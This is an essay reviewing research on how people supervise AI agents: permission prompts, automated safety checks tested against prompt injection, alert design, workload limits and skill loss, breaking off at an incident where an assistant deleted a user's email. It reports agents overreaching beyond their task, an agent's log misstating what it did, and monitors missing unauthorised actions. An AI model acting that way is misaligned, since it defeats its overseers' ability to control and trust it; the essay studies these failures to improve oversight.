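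In ordinary use, people accept 97% of Claude Code's individual permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of these actions are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users also reject 39% of the plans the assistant proposes, so they don't approve everything.

Many users also no longer see some of the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Without an automated check, these users' actions would often go unchecked.

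Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier jobs.

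Two outside groups tested the check against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models with the check on. The check explains little of that result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

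### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making the check the default. The gap is so large that the company's interest is unlikely to explain all of it, but several design choices probably widened it.

The testers weren't working on their own systems and had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

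The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so software designed to recognise dangerous commands could catch them more easily. The same software might miss a polite email that quotes last year's price, because nothing in it looks dangerous. A catch rate means little without a false alarm rate, because a check that blocked every action would catch every dangerous one. The experiment's published results don't include false alarms, but Anthropic had earlier reported that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' assistants.

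All of this evidence comes from coding. Anthropic notes that its figures apply only to Claude Code, not to the other apps that now use the check. The figures don't measure how well the check catches a wrong recipient or an unauthorised discount.

### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of the same check in April. They wrote 128 requests for work on computer infrastructure in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. The assistant made 253 changes in response, and the researchers compared each with what the user had authorised. The check missed 81.0% of the unauthorised changes (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

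| Test | What the check had to catch | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before April 2026 | 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that were flagged later | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, all changes | Changes beyond what an ambiguous request authorised | 81.0% |
| Ji and colleagues, only changes that the check examined | The same | 70.3% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands planted in prompts | 11% |

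Part of the difference arises because the 81.0% includes misses on unauthorised changes that the check never examined, as it is designed to examine only some kinds of action. That is the right figure for a user who wants to know how well the product protects them. The 70.3% is a better measure of the check's judgement.

The tasks explain most of the rest. Anyone who knows what a dangerous command looks like can recognise one without knowing what the user wanted, but in the ambiguous scenarios, whether a change was right depended on what the user meant. If the office manager writes "clear out the old router settings", the assistant might delete a backup that the manager wanted to keep, and nothing in the command would show the mistake.

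The check blocked about 30% of the unauthorised changes it examined and 32% of the authorised ones. On these tasks, it was no better than chance at telling them apart, and making it stricter would only have blocked more of both. Anthropic had found a similar weakness in its own 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic studied, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

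Ji and colleagues did not report how well people would have done on the same changes. Users know what they meant, which should help, but only if they read the prompt. Anthropic has given the check more information about its surroundings since April, so the miss rate may now be lower.

### Fewer and larger approvals

If people reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, it seems sensible to ask them to review plans. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes the purpose as well as the steps. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger.

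*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising assistants that operate websites, with 48 participants. The assistant took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants weren't correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were under way.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment closer to office work. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Each participant worked under one of three arrangements.

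| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Overreach stopped | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The person sets "allow", "ask" or "never" rules beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Cutting the number of prompts by almost half did not make people more selective. The study took about 11 minutes, so people may not have been tired enough for shorter lists to help. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that people automatically read more carefully when they get fewer prompts than against the idea that shorter lists help by reducing fatigue.

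The rules worked less well than hoped because people mostly used them to put off decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were prompted about. That rate is high partly because people who had chosen "never" didn't get a prompt. But this can't fully explain it, because across the whole group the assistant got to read private messages in 19 of 35 cases, compared with 12 of 34 when people had to approve each action individually.

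Going beyond the task isn't always a mistake. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many users would welcome that. But 15 of the 31 people whose rules referred the decision back to them also let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, which is harder to explain. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so a manager's own sense of control is poor evidence that the arrangement works.

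### Showing what will change

A permission prompt can leave out the reason to refuse. Suppose a manager tells the assistant to send an auditor only summary totals, and the assistant later asks permission to send that auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is right and the name looks harmless, but the file contains every invoice. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four prompt designs on cases like this. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, and half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

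| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

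Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information around the consequence may have helped further, but the effect is uncertain. The adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The arrangement made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps. The volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each design.

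Checking forty replies a day with the last design would take about 22 minutes, twice as long as with the short description. That seems worthwhile for quotations and attachments but excessive for appointment confirmations. The benefit would probably be smaller in an office, because half the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe, whereas a manager might see one unsafe request a week and lose the habit of looking.

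A clearer display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with an assistant that uses a web browser. Their final design stated the task's requirements and the assistant's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the answer was right. The effect sizes are uncertain with so few participants, but people often defended a wrong answer by saying the assistant's process looked reasonable.

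In one of the earlier sessions, the assistant's log recorded putting three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held two. This is another reason for a prompt to show the actual cart, attached file or router settings instead of the assistant's account of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the user can undo the action. This would help a manager decide which prompts deserve the extra half minute.

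### Deciding before seeing the draft

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the assistant's. This should reduce automation bias, because they can then compare the assistant's suggestion with their own view.

The best evidence on email comes from *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), in which 300 people wrote a message themselves and then compared it with one from an AI assistant. In one scenario, the user's mother asked about work, and the assistant's reply included confidential information about the employer. The participants' own drafts contained 15.7% of the disclosures that they later rated as harmful. When they chose between the drafts, the figure rose to 38.4%, or 55.0% if "both look good" counts as accepting the assistant's version.

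Writing a safer message first did not stop people from preferring a worse one. Many judged the drafts on tone or wording and didn't think about privacy, which the survey hadn't mentioned. The researchers had chosen messages from older models that contained every sensitive item, so the figures don't show how often a current assistant would disclose them. Because everyone wrote a draft first, the study also can't show whether doing so helped a little.

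Writing every reply twice would defeat the purpose of the assistant. Instead, the manager could enter only the price and the recipient's address before the draft appears, and software could flag any difference. The manager then wouldn't have to notice the mismatch in a well-written paragraph. This approach removes the step where the participants in Zhang's experiment went wrong, though the experiment didn't test it.

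### Planted errors

An employer can check whether a supervisor is paying attention by planting known errors among the real prompts, as Anthropic did once per tester in its experiment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a supervisor who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. The software must block the planted action even if the supervisor approves it, so that a test email with a wrong price, for example, never reaches a client.

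Measuring attention matters because people judge their own badly. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding assistant that sometimes introduced a fault. When the supplied tests still passed despite the fault, participants found and fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, so time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether they had fixed it.

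Planted errors might also keep people alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small, and over the whole experiment people did no better on silent faults after an obvious failure than before one. Their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. Practice may explain some of the rise, but the result suggests telling supervisors what they missed as well as scoring them.

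It takes many planted errors to get a useful estimate of how often a manager catches mistakes. If the manager catches 5 out of 20, the estimate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 49%. Planting 20 errors at one a day takes a month of working days. The errors also have to resemble real ones, because a manager who spots an absurd price may still miss last year's price.

Mitchell and colleagues also point out that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge the supervisor's performance. Supervisors may then learn to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones. For an office manager, it would be fairer to keep the scores private and use them to decide which prompts to drop or redesign.

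### Whether software should approve instead

The case for replacing approvals is based on how supervisors behave in practice. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and it wasn't subject to fatigue. It also frees people to spend time on plans and unusual cases. Hossain and colleagues found a similar benefit when they let their monitoring software block actions. One assistant carried out the harmful action in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, while the number of harmless runs it completed fell only from 104 to 100.

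Automated checks can also use evidence that few people would have time to read. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records what it does and gives a summary to a second model. If the second model rejects the command, the software restores the earlier state. With this check, 6.7% of tasks in one set of 682 ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six existing systems, including Anthropic's. The method suits router settings but not email, because sending a message can't be undone.

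The argument against replacing approvals with software checks is that software often lacks a fact the decision depends on. It may have no record that the manager promised a client last year's price over lunch, or that two customers called Dana are in dispute with each other. The independent test shows that a check can perform badly when the right answer depends on what the user meant. A widely used check also repeats the same mistake for all its users, whereas different supervisors will miss different things.

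People can add protection when they know what to look for. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised assistants on websites designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising, often because they stopped the task as soon as the assistant did something unexpected. Supervising also narrowed their focus, increased their mental load and reduced their sense of control.

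One compromise is for software to settle the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. Hossain and colleagues recommend this for cases where the software lacks evidence. But the person can still approve an action they should stop. In Yan's second arrangement, the model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46.1% of them. Blocking every action the model was unsure about would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions the task required.

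Whether to block a doubtful action or ask the manager depends on how much harm a wrong block would do. A router change that the software flags can usually wait until the manager is at a desk, so blocking it does little harm. A client waiting for a quotation is a better reason to interrupt the manager, who may also know the right price. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even with the check turned on. The reviewer needs to see the actual effects of such a change and have time to read them, because the same person clicking through a prompt between meetings would probably approve it.

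## How much one person can supervise, and for how long

Most of an on-the-loop assistant's actions never produce an approval prompt. To stop a harmful one, the supervisor has to notice it, judge it correctly and act before the harm is done. The chance of a successful intervention is therefore a product:

Chance of stopping the action = chance of noticing it × chance of judging it rightly once noticed × chance of acting in time once judged

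Suppose a manager notices 80% of harmful actions, judges 70% of those correctly, and acts in time on half of the ones judged correctly. The manager then stops only 28 of every 100 harmful actions (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28) and 72 go through, although none of the three rates looks disastrous. Even a manager who noticed every harmful action and judged it correctly would stop only half. Raising a rate by ten percentage points helps most when that rate is the lowest of the three. Acting in time on 60% instead of 50% would stop another 5.6 actions in 100, while noticing 90% instead of 80% would stop only another 3.5.

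The table applies the same calculation, again with invented figures, to a window of seconds for email and a window of minutes for equipment.

| Situation | Notices | Judges rightly | Acts in time | Stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price in an email held for 30 seconds | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Bad router change on a ten-minute timer | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| The same change, but the manager doesn't understand router settings | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

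The manager knows the prices but has no time to check the email against them. The manager has plenty of time to review the router change but may not be able to tell whether it is a good one. A longer hold would help with the email but do little for the router, where the firm needs an automatic test or a technician it can call.

Anyone measuring these rates should count correct judgements only among the actions the supervisor noticed. Suppose half of all harmful actions are obvious, and the supervisor has a 90% chance of noticing each one and a 90% chance of judging it correctly once noticed. For the subtle half, both chances are 10%. Multiplying the two averages, 50% each, gives 25%, but the supervisor would notice and correctly judge 41% of harmful actions, because the actions people notice are mostly the ones that are easy to judge.

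In an experiment reported in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. In the most automated of four versions, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Across all versions, operators took an average of 82 seconds to solve a problem after selecting the drone concerned. Delays caused by operators not noticing that a drone needed attention averaged 264 seconds. Thirty seconds may be enough to veto an action the operator expects and can judge at a glance, but not to work out a problem from the beginning. Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran faster than real time, so the figures are rough.

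### How many assistants one person can watch

Many supervisors will oversee more than one assistant. In a McKinsey survey cited in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), 40% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% the year before.

Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of machines one person can run, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a measure of how far a robot stretches its user's attention. It depends on two times:

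- Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level.
- Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring it back up.

Maximum number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each assistant works well for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. While one works, the supervisor can give 4 minutes to each of five others before returning to it, so one person can supervise at most 20/4 + 1 = 6 assistants.

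*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes this as an upper bound for identical robots that don't depend on one another. A real supervisor will manage fewer robots, and the table shows how quickly the number falls below six.

| What the formula leaves out | Calculation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20/4 + 1 | 6 |
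| The supervisor needs a minute to recall what each assistant was doing | 20/5 + 1 | 5 |
| The supervisor can be busy for only 70% of the time | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 | 4 |
| Each problem waits 6 minutes before the supervisor starts on it | 20/(4 + 6) + 1 | 3 |

The extra minute is the time the supervisor needs to catch up after switching to another assistant. Crandall and colleagues note that a robot's performance may keep falling while its operator catches up. The 70% figure comes from earlier studies, cited by Cummings and Mitchell, in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time did significantly worse. With six assistants, the supervisor would be busy for all 24 minutes of every cycle.

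The last row uses Cummings and Mitchell's correction, which adds waiting time to interaction time. A problem may wait because the supervisor is dealing with another one, or because nobody has noticed it. In their experiment, the correction cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the version. The smallest cut was for the version with the 30-second veto, where the software did most of the work. Waiting for someone to notice a problem made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

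Help from the software sometimes made matters worse. One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to spread out the work, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. An office dashboard that encourages the manager to keep tidying the assistant's task list could have the same effect.

The formula assumes that the supervisor can take problems in turn, so it fails most seriously when several assistants need help at once. This could happen if six assistants rely on the same incorrect price list. At 4 minutes each, the supervisor reaches the last one after 20 minutes. If the harm sets in after 10 minutes, three of the six get help too late.

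Even a few assistants can be too many for one person to supervise if they need different amounts of attention. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues ask whether each robot can be left alone for long enough for the operator to deal with the others. If router problems take 15 minutes to sort out and the mailbox assistant needs checking every ten minutes, one person can't properly supervise both.

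Neglect time also depends on what the supervisor believes. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can, and finds that the two most common fan-out models overestimate the number of robots people manage. The further the operator's belief is from the truth, the fewer robots they actually manage. If an assistant can work alone for 20 minutes, a manager who trusts it for only 10 wastes attention on needless checks, and one who trusts it for 40 leaves it failing for 20 minutes.

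The formula doesn't fit office assistants perfectly. In Olsen and Goodrich's simplest example, a robot stops at a tree and waits, so the supervisor can see that it needs help. An assistant that has misread the price list keeps sending replies at full speed, and nothing on the screen shows that its neglect time has run out. For this kind of error, the fan-out figure is far too high because it assumes that the supervisor's few minutes of attention will go where they are needed.

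When an assistant knows it needs help, its question joins a queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models a person who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent that asks early can work on other parts of its task while it waits, but if it could have answered the question itself, it may delay another agent that needs the person. In the model, giving agents more work that they can do independently can also make them ask sooner, which increases the demand on the person.

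Several supervisors could share the queue. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, NASA, 2025) studies teams of remote pilots who jointly manage more aircraft than there are pilots. Whoever is free can take the next problem, which shortens the wait, but people then have to switch between aircraft as well as between tasks. Sharing has a similar drawback in an office, where the colleague who is free may know nothing about the client.

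There is little data on how many AI tools people can handle. Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers, and Fortune (2026) reports that they felt more productive with up to three AI tools but much less productive with four or more. Those whose jobs demanded a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to The Decoder. These findings are self-reported, and workers with four tools may have harder jobs. The number of tools is also a poor measure of supervisory workload, since one assistant that runs a busy mailbox can need more attention than three that seldom act.

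*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting the amount of review, which is easier to defend than limiting the number of assistants. An organisation sets a maximum workload for each reviewer over a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the load exceeds a limit, the system has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. In on-the-loop systems, however, the assistant normally carries on however far behind the supervisor falls.

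### When most alerts are false

A supervisor who can't check everything needs software to pick out what to check. A commentary published by Mondaq argues that the most advanced agents are already too fast and too opaque for people to follow, so machines must monitor the agents and send people warnings they can act on. How well this works depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are.

Suppose 1 action in 500 is harmful, and an alert catches 90% of the harmful actions but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 50,000 actions:

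- 100 are harmful, and the software flags 90 of them.
- 49,900 are harmless, and the software flags 998 of them.

The supervisor gets 1,088 alerts, of which only 90, or about 8%, are for harmful actions. The rest are false alarms. The software wrongly flags only 2% of harmless actions, but false alarms still dominate because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 499 to 1.

| Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
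|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 100% | 2% | 9% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 31% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 47% |

Cutting false alarms by 90% would make nearly half the alerts real, while catching every harmful action would barely change the supervisor's experience. The 0.4% in the third row is the rate at which Anthropic's automated check blocked ordinary actions by its employees' coding assistants. It is unknown whether a check on client email could match that rate.

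With the original figures, the office assistant's 41 actions a day would produce about nine alerts every ten working days, and a real one about every 14 working days. A manager who dismisses an alert unread will therefore be right eleven times out of twelve. But if opening an alert takes 2 minutes and a harmful action wastes an hour, opening an alert saves about 5 minutes on average, so the manager should open them all. Most checks find nothing, however, and the manager only rarely sees an hour saved. If this leads the manager to open only half of the alerts, the share of harmful actions that reach a person's attention falls from 90% to 45%, although the software hasn't changed.

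Adding more alarms does not solve the problem. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, accepted that operators of large plants need alarms to find a fault quickly but warned that too many flashing red lights would confuse them. She also asked who would notice when the alarm system itself had stopped working. In an office that gets a real alert once in 14 working days, that failure could go unnoticed for weeks.

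One remedy is to rank alerts by urgency. An alert about a price below the minimum on the price list could interrupt the manager's meeting, while one about an unusual phrase could wait for a list at the end of the day. Grouping related alerts also helps. If all six branch routers lose the same line, one message should report it.

### Losing track of what the assistant is doing

Watching the assistant more closely can't make up for poor alerts for long. Bainbridge cites 1950 vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults was a job for automatic alarms. An old method of keeping operators attentive was to make them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

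Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants and aircraft. She mainly argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Engineers install a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working well. A person can't check fast, complex decisions one by one in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

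Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. The office manager has the same problem when a meeting ends and a client is angry about a reply. Before calling back, the manager needs to know what the assistant promised, what the client answered and whether a delivery is already on its way.

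In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects this kind of situation awareness. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying stored rules. When the expert system failed, participants with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The loss of situation awareness was smaller when people kept some control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program choose a route can see the same facts without working out what each one means for the choice, as they would have to if they were choosing the route themselves.

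A more detailed dashboard probably won't restore the manager's awareness of the business by itself. Deciding how to reply to one difficult client may teach the manager more about the business than reading forty summaries.

Later experiments mostly gave similar results, though with plenty of exceptions. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 of them, using selection criteria that even the sceptics Jamieson and Skraaning call reasonable. They ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated and compared this order with the order of the results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (the same order).

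| What the experiments measured | Number of studies | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when a person takes over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better results in normal operation and worse results after a breakdown. Of the 11 studies of situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The drop in workload was just short of statistical significance.

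The trade-off was much sharper in six studies where automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In those studies, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for takeovers. At least half of them didn't test a takeover, so the second figure comes from at most three studies. If it holds, it matters a great deal for on-the-loop supervision, where by definition the automation chooses the action. An assistant that finds last year's quotation and this year's price list, but leaves the manager to pick the price, would keep most of the convenience and perhaps most of the manager's awareness.

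Tau measures only the order of results, so a large negative value doesn't mean that performance collapsed. Students took part in all but four of the experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in any reasonably complex real system. Their objection applies more to a telecoms control room than to a mailbox, but is still a good reason to measure takeovers in the workplace instead of calculating them from laboratory results.

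### Losing the skill to step in

Awareness can return within half an hour, but lost skill takes longer to rebuild. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who spends long enough only monitoring becomes a novice again, but has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

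The best-known recent evidence on AI comes from a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres, where doctors began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, covering 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

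*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of this kind in its search. It treats the result as an early signal because the study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and other things may have changed over the six months. A real loss of a fifth within three months would be alarming, but the study can't establish that the AI caused the decline.

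The evidence on programmers is more about how they behave while supervising than about what they forget. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers relied on a coding agent's plan to predict what it would do, assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review. These habits would let errors through, but they could come from haste or trust as easily as from lost skill. Showing skill loss would require testing the same people without the agent, before and after months of using it.

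How far this applies to an office depends on which ability the job needs. Spotting a growth on a moving image is a perceptual skill that doctors use many times a day, whereas catching last year's price in a quotation mostly requires knowing this year's. A manager who stops writing quotations may never learn that the price went up in February, and that gap in knowledge can open in a single day. Tone and tact with difficult clients are closer to a skill and may fade more slowly.

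Network work resembles the plants Bainbridge described much more closely. An engineer diagnoses faults from patterns learned over years. Serious faults are rare, so an assistant that handles all the easy ones removes most of the engineer's practice. In a small firm, the office manager never had this skill, and the danger is that the outside technician, who once visited every month, now comes once a year and no longer remembers how the branches are connected.

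### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight takes attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and extended use of automation weakens all of these. The person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, so extended use makes them less able to oversee it.

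Developers train AI assistants partly on people's approvals, and a tired supervisor approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour outputs that are easy to approve, which discourages careful reading still further. This feedback loop can arise without any developer intending it, because approval is easier to measure than careful scrutiny.

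Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and temporary, and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions over many steps while the person tries to keep up. They also cite users' own reports of fading attention and early brain-activity evidence from people who wrote essays with AI, and argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt in time.

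The paper partly accepts another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, since several of its own proposals are tools. But an explanation helps only a person who reads it critically, and it can create trust the agent hasn't earned. An interface also can't shorten a long shift or supply expertise that the supervisor lacks.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The paper's answer is that nobody has shown this, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Alignment that relies on people's ratings also inherits the raters' weaknesses.

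The reply about tools is the most convincing of the three because it fits the findings on passive processing and doesn't depend on how fast people deteriorate. The reply about adaptation is weaker. Self-reports and one early study of essay writers are weak evidence about a person who has supervised an agent for a year, and rapid change in agents doesn't show that people can't adapt. The reply about alignment is sound for now.

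The evidence supports parts of the argument better than the whole. It is well established that people monitor reliable automation poorly, and there is reasonable evidence that they take over less well after leaving more of the work to it. The direct evidence that using AI erodes unaided skill comes from a single Polish study, which is suggestive. That study measured how well doctors found growths on their own, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes, so the link between skill loss and worse oversight is still an inference. The training loop is a plausible hypothesis.

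Supervising with feedback may instead teach, at least for a while, since the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues tested improved after seeing their earlier results. It would be safer to claim only that supervision degrades supervisors' skills when it replaces practice and doesn't show them what they missed. A decisive test would assign some people to supervise an assistant for several months and others to keep doing the work, then give both groups the same set of faulty actions to catch.

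### Rotation, unaided work and drills

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts for long or risky work, and regular practice without AI. They take these measures from research on other kinds of work and call for tests with agents, so it is only a reasonable guess that the measures would help people supervise assistants.

Rotating supervisors reduces fatigue, but each new supervisor starts out less aware of the situation. If one person can watch a quiet screen for half an hour and the next needs 15 minutes to catch up, the overlap adds 50% to staff time. Two-hour shifts would cut that to 12.5%, but they are much longer than a person can stay vigilant. Rotation therefore suits a network control centre, which has several qualified people and screens that need constant watching. A small firm may have nobody to rotate with, so its manager would do better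 to rely on alerts and check the assistant's work at two fixed times a day.

Regular unaided work has the strongest case because it maintains both skill and awareness. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Operators at one automated plant switched the process to manual at night unless management was present, apparently without needing encouragement. For the office manager, writing four of the forty daily replies would take about eight minutes. These should be quotations and complaints, since confirming appointments teaches nothing useful. Writing a quotation also requires the manager to open the price list, where they would see the February increase.

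Unaided work takes time, and a person who is out of practice makes mistakes too, which reach real clients. For routers, it is safer to practise on a spare device or to have the technician make one planned change a month by hand.

Drills prepare people for events too rare for ordinary practice. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach how a process generally behaves, but fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She therefore wanted drills to teach general ways of finding a problem instead of fixed responses, and found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. She held that only an automatic response would work for failures that unfold within seconds, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS did.

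A useful office drill would begin without warning, while the assistant is partway through a job. The technician might disconnect the assistant while it is changing the third of six branch routers, then ask the manager to find out which branches have changed and restore video calls. Unlike a drill that starts from a tidy, familiar state, this would test the manager's awareness as well as their skill.

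Supervision may also be teachable. *ParallelPilot* (2026), which describes an interface for running several coding agents at once, reports that six participants compared the work to managing people. It suggests training in how to divide tasks, set checkpoints and allocate attention, but leaves open whether lessons from human management improve the supervision of agents. Those lessons may not carry over, because a good manager relies on subordinates who can be held to account and who learn from the relationship.

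Each drill should give the firm times to use in the intervention product. Suppose the manager notices the fault after 5 minutes, needs 25 to find the cause and takes 2 to fix it. If a branch can manage without its connection for an hour, the manager can fix the fault in time. If it can manage for only ten minutes, the chance of acting in time is close to zero, and the firm should stop letting the assistant change that router unless someone faster is on duty.

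## Stopping the assistant and taking back control

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, saw her AI assistant deleting her email and knew at once that it was wrong. She couldn't stop it in time because all she had on her phone was a chat with the assistant. She described the incident on X on February 23, 2026. Her first post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026).

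### What happened to Yue's inbox

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions by chat message. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

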